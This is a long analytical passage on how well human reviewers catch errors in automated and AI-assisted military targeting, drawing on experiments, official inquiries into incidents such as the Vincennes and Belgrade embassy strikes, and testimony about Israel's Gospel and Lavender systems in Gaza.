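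In *Black Box Warfare*, the largest study with military personnel, researchers tested a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, a post on a security blog, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that adding explanations of the recommendation reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

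This is important evidence against the idea that soldiers approve anything a computer suggests. It seems to conflict with testimony about approvals in Gaza, though both could be true if people behave differently when observed, as one of the blog's readers suggested. The term "aversion" also needs care, because a reviewer who hesitates over an algorithm's recommendation to bomb a crowded building may be wrongly dismissing good analysis or may be doing the job properly. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what share of the right recommendations reviewers approved, and what share of the wrong ones. Likewise, an explanation that raises approval is an improvement only if it raises approval of right recommendations more than wrong ones.

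In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die in a fictional war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About 48 per cent of the cadets moved towards this recommendation, and the robot was as influential as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved the first time moved towards the new recommendation too.

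The dilemma has no correct answer, so the study cannot measure how well cadets catch errors. It also had no group that answered the question three times without advice, and some people may change their minds just because they are asked again. The cadets' written reasons are more useful. Few said they were following the adviser, and most explained the new choice in terms of lives saved or the duty to protect civilians. If officers do the same, a log of their justifications for each approval would contain sensible reasons but not show how much the software had shaped the decision.

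Two experiments by Paul Lushenko measure attitudes instead of decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so that the effect of each feature can be estimated. Technical, operational and oversight features all affected the officers' trust. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports that service members were sceptical about working with AI in a hypothetical war with a major power. These surveys do not show how the respondents would handle a recommendation after reviewing hundreds of others that day.

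### What review catches and what it costs

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones lets 50 through, and one who catches 90 per cent lets 10 through.

The catch rate alone does not show how well a reviewer performs, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every error. If the better reviewer also rejects a fifth of the 900 correct recommendations, 180 real targets are not attacked, and some of those may be launchers that later fire on the reviewer's own side. Anyone who reports how many errors a review process stops should also report how many correct recommendations it blocks.

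Reviewing all 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each takes about 5.6 person-hours. Unnamed Israeli officers described spending only seconds on each target, in accounts that Fortune (2024) could not verify. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 person-hours, which 42 people on 12-hour shifts could complete in a day. US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, and spending half an hour on each would occupy about 15 people on the same shifts. An army that saves nearly 2,000 staff through software could spare them. Delay is a harder problem than staffing, because some targets move.

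An army could also save time by reviewing some recommendations for longer than others. If it gave 30 minutes to the 200 nearest to homes, schools and hospitals and 20 seconds to the other 800, the total would be about 104 hours. But this works only if the map of those places is right, because a school listed as a barracks would get only 20 seconds of review.

None of the experiments shows that half an hour of review produces a 90 per cent catch rate, or that 20 seconds produces 50 per cent. Extra time helps when the reviewer can spend it on evidence independent of the recommendation. An analyst who spends 30 minutes on the old database entry for the warehouse will still see an arms depot, but one who spends ten of those minutes on recent street-level photographs might notice that there is flour at the site.

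### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice is a popular remedy, but it did not prevent the errors described above. In both the aircraft and the robot experiments, people answered first, and many then abandoned their answer. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the remedy may still have helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, by Buçinca and colleagues, in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust. Examples of cognitive forcing include a compulsory pause for thought and showing the advice only on request.

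Explanations reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel, but that is different from reducing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs push people to verify the output independently. The review also found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the date of the image behind a label.

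Training is the remedy armed forces prefer, and Nadibaidze and colleagues also recommend it. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but the researchers did not assign training at random. In the 2023 survey, people with a moderate background in AI were the most ready to follow an algorithm. This gives some reason for caution, because a half-day briefing might bring a complete novice to that level. A fair and inexpensive test would give half of an incoming class the course at once and the other half the same course a term later, with both halves doing the aircraft task in between.

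Planted errors are deliberately wrong recommendations that supervisors mix in with real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. The wrong advice in these experiments was in effect a planted error, so the experiments show that the method can measure a reviewer's performance. None of them tested whether reviewers improve when told which errors they missed. There is some indirect evidence that occasional planted errors might keep people alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. To support a claim that a reviewer catches at least 90 per cent of errors, supervisors would need about 30 planted errors with none missed. They would also need a reliable way to remove any missed planted error from the queue before anyone acts on it.

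If two reviewers each catch half of the 100 errors, independently of each other, 25 get through instead of 50. If the second reviewer looks at the same screen and knows that a colleague has already approved, the two will tend to miss the same errors, and in the worst case all 50 still get through even though the review takes twice as many people. None of these experiments used pairs of reviewers, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An army that adds a second reviewer should at least hide the first verdict from that person and give them a different source of information.

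Militaries are relying on human review in live operations, but I can find no experiment here that tested any of these remedies directly, by changing one feature of the review process for trained targeting staff and counting the errors that got through.

### Whether weak review can be worse than none

Some critics argue that human review can make things worse by lending respectability to a flawed system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They draw on a 2022 article by Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. They also point to a legal incentive. Some rights under the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency that adds even a passive reviewer may escape the duties that come with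 those rights.

The first of the argument's two claims is that reviewers do not catch enough errors, and the evidence for it is mixed. Holbrook's participants did very badly and the cadets did fairly well. Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses mainly in decision tasks. The combination did better than either alone where the AI was no better than the people. This makes sense, because people who are better at a task than the software are also better placed to know when it is wrong. It suggests that review is most useful where the software is weak, such as in a new theatre of war, provided that the reviewers know the place.

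The other claim is that the promise of review leads officials to field systems they would otherwise refuse, or to use systems more often. This is plausible, but no experiment described here tests it. If it is true, a reviewer who catches half the errors does not reduce the total number of errors once the army acts on twice as many recommendations. Researchers could test the claim by showing procurement officers the same system with the same error rate, with and without a promise of human review, and asking whether they would approve it.

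Critics have shown that human review can be nominal, but not that it usually is. Either way, they are right to demand that a rule calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" come with evidence of what that judgment achieves. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who use AI at work about how often they override it. Override rates alone are ambiguous, because a reviewer who accepts 99 per cent of recommendations might have excellent software or might have stopped reading them. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors would distinguish the two cases.

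### From an online survey to a strike cell

In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform differently on such an identification task. Their later study found that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public had. Results from the public therefore do not apply to soldiers, and results from cadets may not apply to a sergeant with ten years in intelligence. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned, mid-career and senior officers.

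The experiments differ from real targeting even more in their conditions than in their participants. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer had no consequences. A targeting shift lasts hours, and the reviewer may be tired, angry, or frightened for friends at the front. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* under Schneier's post, respondents who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and suggest using virtual reality to add stress.

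Errors were also far more common in the experiments than would be acceptable in a working system, and in the aircraft task the advice was wrong about half the time. If Lyell and Coiera are right that consistently accurate automation makes people less watchful, a reviewer who sees one bad recommendation in fifty will be less watchful than the cadets were. But a real analyst can ask a colleague, request another drone pass or refuse to decide, and the survey respondents could do none of these things. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low for real use.

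The aircraft surveys also leave out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Respondents always saw advice after giving their own answer, so the surveys did not test whether people rely on the absence of a warning. In targeting, a person could make this error by assuming there are no civilians near a building because the map shows none, when nobody has entered them. Such errors may be more dangerous than accepting a wrong recommendation, since there is no recommendation on the screen to question.

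People in a strike cell work under orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up and not from any individual's bias. A commander who wants 300 targets by morning has a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this through laboratory experiments on teams that vary the procedures.

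## Inquiries into earlier accidents with automated and database-driven targeting

Official inquiries examine, sometimes second by second, decisions people made under pressures that experiments leave out. Several of the best-documented accidents happened before armed forces used machine learning to find targets, and the inquiries trace how the people who were supposed to catch a wrong label or location missed it.

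### A correct radar track and a wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes his findings and his superiors' comments on them.

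Aegis recorded the flight on tape, along with the buttons its operators pressed. According to the tapes, the airliner had climbed steadily to about 12,950 feet by the time the ship fired, was transmitting a civilian code, and was inside its air corridor. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The mistake began with the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator selected the airliner just after take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the equipment kept receiving replies from the area around the airport, which the Iranian military also used. It picked up a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the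 ground, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the track on the shared display.

The crew had a timetable that listed the flight, but the plane took off 27 minutes late. One officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the plane was about 15 miles away, the sailor coordinating tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and he had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

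Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's reports differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor read out the shrinking distance and his listeners took it for altitude. The large shared display did not show altitude, so the crew could spot the error only by looking at a small console readout.

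Automation bias alone does not explain why the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helped create the airliner's false label, but the crew then trusted one another's spoken reports over a correct radar track. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military investigation, thought Captain Will Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Fogarty therefore recommended design changes, such as putting altitude on the large display and making the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to train with mock airliners flying among the targets.

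The air-warfare adviser's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report that the plane was diving might have been pivotal, and issued the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a hostile plane could have attacked from 13,000 feet, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, took his advice to withdraw the letter. Nobody was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

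### Crews trained to trust the software

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, including the American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misclassified one jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

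The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three weaknesses. The military identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Links between air-defence systems were poor, so a battery had few ways to check its classification against another sensor. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

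That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has seconds to respond. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots wrongly shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets they engaged (18 per cent) were friendly. This is the base-rate problem again, and a test that measured only how well Patriot hit incoming missiles would not have revealed it.

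The board's summary describes how the Army set up the system and trained its crews, but not what the operators were thinking when the missiles launched. It also states that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The finding about deference is therefore stronger as a criticism of Army policy than as evidence of automation bias in a particular operator. Blaming crews for accepting the system's classification would be misplaced if the Army taught them to accept it.

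The board, an advisory panel, recommended fixing the IFF system, improving the links between air-defence systems, giving operators more oversight and control, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not cover discipline.

### When the warning never comes

More operator control helps only if operators can tell when their equipment has failed. Early on 22 December 2024, during Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Its two aviators ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. A second missile passed just behind the other jet.

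The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with heavy redactions. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Gettysburg's IFF system and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share data, had been failing for weeks. People aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". Investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

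Sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They therefore had no way of knowing that the lack of a friendly reply from the jets was meaningless. A display that clearly marked the system as failed would have given them a reason to ask the carrier before firing. Someone eventually called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

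*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology but blamed the captain most, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged him against the "totality of information" available, whereas Fogarty had judged Rogers on the information his crew gave him. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on their consoles, so Rogers might have been judged more harshly under the later standard. An inquiry's choice between these tests can determine whether it faults a commander who acts on a wrong recommendation.

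The Navy told reporters it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software faults, some of them common across the fleet, and had started 15 training initiatives. The captain, Justin Hodges, left his post in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports the Navy relieved him, but Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* says he left through a normal change of command. The Navy says it took action against those involved but will not publish the penalties.

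On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. The soldiers had sheltered in bunkers that morning until a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and the drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. Radar had not detected it and no alarm sounded before the impact, according to the Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). No press account of the attack or of the Army's report names AI as a cause.

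Better detection software might not have been enough to save the soldiers. In sworn statements quoted by the AP, soldiers said they had asked for a counter-drone system for the port but did not get one. One soldier said the Army had called it "not a priority" for the site. Another said a request for overhead cover was refused. The Army nevertheless concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties. The readable parts of the report recommend commendations but no discipline, and offer little on how to prevent a similar attack.

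### Old records and fixed beliefs

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest real precedent for the warehouse example, in which an old database entry passes every check. On 7 May, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft hit the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office, the only target the CIA selected in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). The CIA had a street address for the office but not its exact position. An officer used outdated maps and compared street numbers to estimate the position, and picked the wrong building.

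As a second safeguard, reviewers checked proposed targets against databases of places that forces must not hit. This should have caught the error, but China had moved its embassy to a new building in 1996 and the databases still listed the old one. A clerk with an up-to-date list of diplomatic addresses could have checked every embassy in the city. According to The New York Times, the CIA's inspector general also found that an analyst had raised concerns that no one acted on.

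*Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that CIA director George Tenet had warned about the databases in a secret paper two months before the bombing. He called for keeping them ready for the military's daily use instead of updating them in a crisis. The military also knew about the weakness in Patriot's IFF system before 2003, and the Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. In all three cases somebody knew of the fault beforehand, but the people approving the attack did not get a working check in time.

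In his testimony to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999) accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure and attributed the bombing to a series of errors. He later dismissed one CIA officer and reprimanded six others. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, promised to change the targeting procedures in his own testimony, published as *Text* (Hamre, 1999). The 2026 strike on the Minab school was reportedly caused by outdated coordinates, which suggests that the problem persisted despite those promises.

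A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike involved no AI. Three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they believed Islamic State would use in another attack. They followed one for about eight hours, then fired a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers that observers thought might hold explosives probably held water.

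The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. He found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Drone footage showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended better information sharing, a stronger check for civilians, and a "red team" to challenge the prevailing interpretation before a strike.

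The Kabul strike shows that people can make a fatal misidentification without an algorithm, which gives some support to advocates of decision-support software. But software would not necessarily have prevented the strike. A program that searched for white Corollas visiting suspicious addresses might have flagged the same car and made the observers more confident. Software that looked only for children might have been more useful.

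### What logs reveal and what inquiries miss

Inquiries can compare what witnesses remember with what machines recorded. After the Vincennes accident, several sailors recalled the airliner being at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or impact. The tapes show it passing that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Without the tapes, the sailors' agreement would have been persuasive evidence that the airliner dived before it was hit, which it did not. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the tapes also corrected Crowe's first public account, in which the plane was diving and outside its corridor.

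Fogarty could also compare how two crews assessed the same plane. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship. A similar inquiry into a Maven strike would depend on how much the software had logged.

Even with good logs, the military usually investigates itself. The Vincennes inquiry contradicted Crowe's first account, and Crowe then recommended withdrawing the inquiry's only censure. Fleet Forces Command's public summary of the Gettysburg investigation, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites training, teamwork and crew members' failure to speak up, but leaves out the broken IFF system. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded at Port Shuaiba, has asked Congress for an outside investigation. There is a precedent for this. After Army inquiries into a 1991 friendly-fire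 death found everyone's actions reasonable, senators asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, to examine whether those inquiries were adequate.

Self-investigation does not always protect those in charge. Investigators strongly blamed the Gettysburg's captain, and the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk. When an institution investigates itself, its criticisms are probably more reliable than its exonerations, since investigators have little reason to invent faults.

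Bias in which accidents get investigated is harder to correct. The loss of an airliner or a US jet, or the bombing of an embassy, forces an inquiry, but a strike on a farmer's truck may not. The US military at first defended the Kabul strike and acknowledged the mistake only after journalists had investigated. Inquiries also usually cannot establish how often an error happens, because a crew that misreads an altitude but holds its fire causes no accident to study. The Patriot board could say more about frequency because it had a count of sorties.

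Militaries could learn more by investigating near misses as thoroughly as accidents. On 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before the Vincennes fired, the US warship Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. The American embassy sent a letter of apology, but the naval task force did not send airline timetables to its ships until 28 June.

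## Testimony about Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

Public information about the software that Israel has used to find targets in Gaza since October 2023 comes mainly from anonymous intelligence officers and the military's replies to them. The Vincennes investigators, by contrast, had data tapes and named witnesses. Most of the intelligence officers spoke to Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

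### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is a target-recommendation system for buildings and other objects. According to the Israeli military (IDF, 2024), it combines separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for a link to an armed group. The military first used it operationally in 2021. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the unit behind the system as a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted calls and records of people's movements.

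Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that it went from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 in a day during the May 2021 operation. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates a 72,900 per cent increase by assuming that the daily rate lasted all year, but points out that the figures count nominated targets, not strikes.

According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resemble known militants. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Developers give the program examples of people they believe to be militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, instead of marking them as civilians. The program then scores the unlabelled people by their similarity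 to the examples. This method is suitable when nobody has a reliable list of people who are not militants. But without confirmed civilians in the data, developers cannot easily tell how many civilians the program flags, so somebody has to check a sample of its results by hand.

Fortune reports the officers' claim that the program's training examples included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If so, the program would have learned to give higher scores to people who live and communicate like rescue workers.

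Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the military's digital tools in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to GreatReporter, the organisation found military publications describing methods that link a person to an armed group through social contacts, shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address. It cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs are not public. If the program does use such signals, the war would have caused another distribution shift that made them less reliable, because displaced civilians also move often and borrow relatives' phones.

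The third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts the military when a marked person has come home. Soldiers in the 2026 documentary *NAZA* say the system used children's words to confirm that their fathers were home, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). It is unclear whether the name refers to a program or a procedure. Human Rights Watch also lists a tool that estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack.

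### What six officers said in 2024

Abraham's *Lavender*, published in April 2024, is his main account of the AI system of the same name. It draws on testimony from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost entirely on Lavender, which marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They described a blanket permission to adopt its lists without having to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

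One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and described the reviewer's role as a "stamp of approval". The officers knew that about 10 per cent of the selections were wrong and that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to an armed group or none at all.

Checking for a man's voice or name gives no evidence about whether the person belongs to an armed group. A reviewer would notice the mistake if a fighter had given his old phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother, or if a male nurse's calls resembled a fighter's.

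Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts about a month. A directorate with hundreds of staff could have managed that if commanders had accepted fewer strikes in the meantime.

The officers also said the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present, because the men were easier to find there. Two of them said early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside one junior operative. They said the number could exceed 100 for senior commanders.

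### What the military says

The military denied the story on the day it appeared, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (Washington Times, 2024). It published a longer explanation in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026.

According to the IDF, every intelligence officer must follow a binding procedure in which a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. The procedure allows attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to military action, on members of organised armed groups, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. An operational commander, rather than the officers who identify targets, decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. The commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the civilian harm for each strike separately,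 never by category.

Analysts must examine the sources behind a Habsora suggestion, and any other relevant information, before deciding whether the object is a military target. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It says that staff keep the data current and verified, and that being listed is not enough to make someone a target. The software does not issue strike orders or produce new intelligence, and in the military's view it reduces errors because analysts see more of the relevant material.

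Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the testimony, because the IDF is describing its rules, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks in 2023. A reviewer who confirms that a marked person is male has technically not relied on the software alone. If both accounts are accurate, the officers are describing people who broke the official procedure or followed it only in form.

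The two accounts contradict each other on other points. If officers had blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists, analysts were not independently examining each person. And a program that scores people by their likely membership of Hamas is a system that tries to identify operatives, which the military says it does not have. The military does not mention scores or a threshold in its explanation. It also does not say how many people were in the database, how many of them analysts rejected or how long the checks took, so the public cannot test the claim that errors fell.

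The military's descriptions of the Gospel have also shifted. Dawn quotes an earlier statement that the system uses "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF now says that its tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". By "target" it may mean a candidate in the first statement and an approved target in the second, but readers could easily have taken the first to describe what the officers alleged.

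### Where the figure of 3,700 comes from

News outlets often repeat 3,700 as the number of people whom Lavender wrongly marked. The figure comes from multiplying 37,000 by the 10 per cent error rate that officers described in a sample, a calculation that depends on several assumptions. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, instead presents it as a finding of the army's own internal check.

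The 10 per cent error rate most likely refers to the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, since the checkers reportedly sampled the list itself. Fighters are a small minority in Gaza, so any other definition of "error rate" could give a very different number.

The sample also has to represent the whole list. If the checkers found 30 errors among 300 randomly chosen names, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7 to 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. If they found five errors among 50 names, the range would be 1,600 to 7,900 people.

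An error rate measured from a random sample also goes out of date if the army later lowers the score threshold. Suppose the army first marks the 20,000 people with the highest scores, 10 per cent of them wrongly. It then adds the next 17,000, of whom 25 per cent are wrongly marked because their scores are lower. The list now has 6,250 errors, a rate of 17 per cent, but officers still quote the 10 per cent from the original check.

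The checkers also needed to know the truth about each person they checked. If they used the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. They needed a definition of "wrong" as well. A man who once did paid work for Hamas's civil administration might count as correctly linked to Hamas, although that work alone does not make him a lawful target under the law of armed conflict.

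The 3,700 wrongly marked people would mean 3,700 wrongful attacks only if the army attacked everyone on the list and reviewers removed nobody. Neither is likely. If the army attacked a random half of the list, there would be about 1,850 wrongful attacks.

The attacks were probably not random, however, and this could have raised the error rate. Suppose 1,000 people are marked, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians. If 30 per cent of the fighters and 90 per cent of the civilians go home during a given period, the system that watches for homecomings will raise 270 alerts for fighters and 90 for civilians. A quarter of the alerts would be for civilians, even though the list was 90 per cent correct. These figures are hypothetical, but fighters in a war do spend less time at home than their neighbours. An interviewee in *NAZA* described a night when strikes on the homes of several Hamas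 company commanders killed their families, while the commanders survived because they were out fighting.

None of these calculations counts relatives and neighbours who died in the same buildings.

### Software errors and human decisions

Someone had to choose a threshold before Lavender's reported scores could mark anyone as a target, and Woodcock and Rehak describe that threshold as adjustable. People also chose to include junior members, to accept a 10 per cent error rate, and to check little beyond a person's sex. One officer defended the arrangement to journalists, saying that a low-ranking militant did not justify much manpower in wartime, so the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error.

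The number of civilian deaths that commanders tolerated may have mattered much more than the software's accuracy. If an army made 100 strikes on homes, ten of them against wrongly identified men, and each strike killed an average of three bystanders, 300 bystanders and the ten men would die. A perfect list would spare the ten men, but if the army still made 100 strikes, 300 bystanders would still die. If it cancelled the ten mistaken strikes and did not replace them, 270 bystanders would die. Halving the average number of bystanders killed per strike would save 150 people without any change to the software. The officers said the rules allowed 15 or 20 bystander deaths per strike, far more than the average of three in this example.

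The military says it judges each strike individually. This could be compatible with a limit for each rank, if officers estimated the deaths for each house and approved any number below the limit. *NAZA* takes its title from the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and its interviewees use the word as a unit, so "twenty NAZA" means up to 20 approved civilian deaths. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* (2026), a baby counts the same as an adult. The officers' figures are approved maximums rather than predictions, so they cannot be multiplied by a number of strikes to give a death toll.

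Pressure to strike more targets also came from people. TRT Haber, citing +972, reports that when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told 1,500 targets had been struck in the first 48 hours, he asked why it was not 5,000. TRT Haber's language is openly hostile to Israel, so this anecdote needs better support. If true, it would explain why 20-second reviews seemed normal to the people doing them.

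### What later reporting has added

The military has confirmed in its replies that the Gospel and Lavender exist and that analysts used them to look for targets and militants. The New Zealand Herald, citing two people, reports that the IDF turned to the Gospel when its prepared stock of targets ran low, which allowed the bombing to continue uninterrupted. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Washington Post investigation found that senior officers had argued about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether recommendations received enough scrutiny. The two accounts share some wording and probably come from the same investigation. The accounts still matter because they come from different reporters and describe doubts among senior officers. Neither gives an error rate.

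*NAZA*, a film Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, features 24 anonymous interviewees and opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. One of them put Lavender's margin of error at 15 per cent and said it had identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* infers from one interviewee's answers that this person helped develop the system.

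These figures do not simply replace those of 2024, because they count phone numbers rather than people. 37,000 people with 60,000 to 70,000 numbers would have 1.6 to 1.9 each on average, which is plausible. The speaker might also be describing a different month or a lower threshold. An error rate of 15 per cent would mean 9,000 to 10,500 wrong numbers, but the number of people wrongly marked could differ, because some would have had two phones and others would have shared one. The higher rate does weaken the case for treating 10 per cent as the system's fixed error rate.

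The interviewee also mentioned an elderly woman who died with her family in a strike based on Lavender's analysis. If she was the marked person, even the check that the target was a man either failed or was never made. The film gives no date, place or second source for the case.

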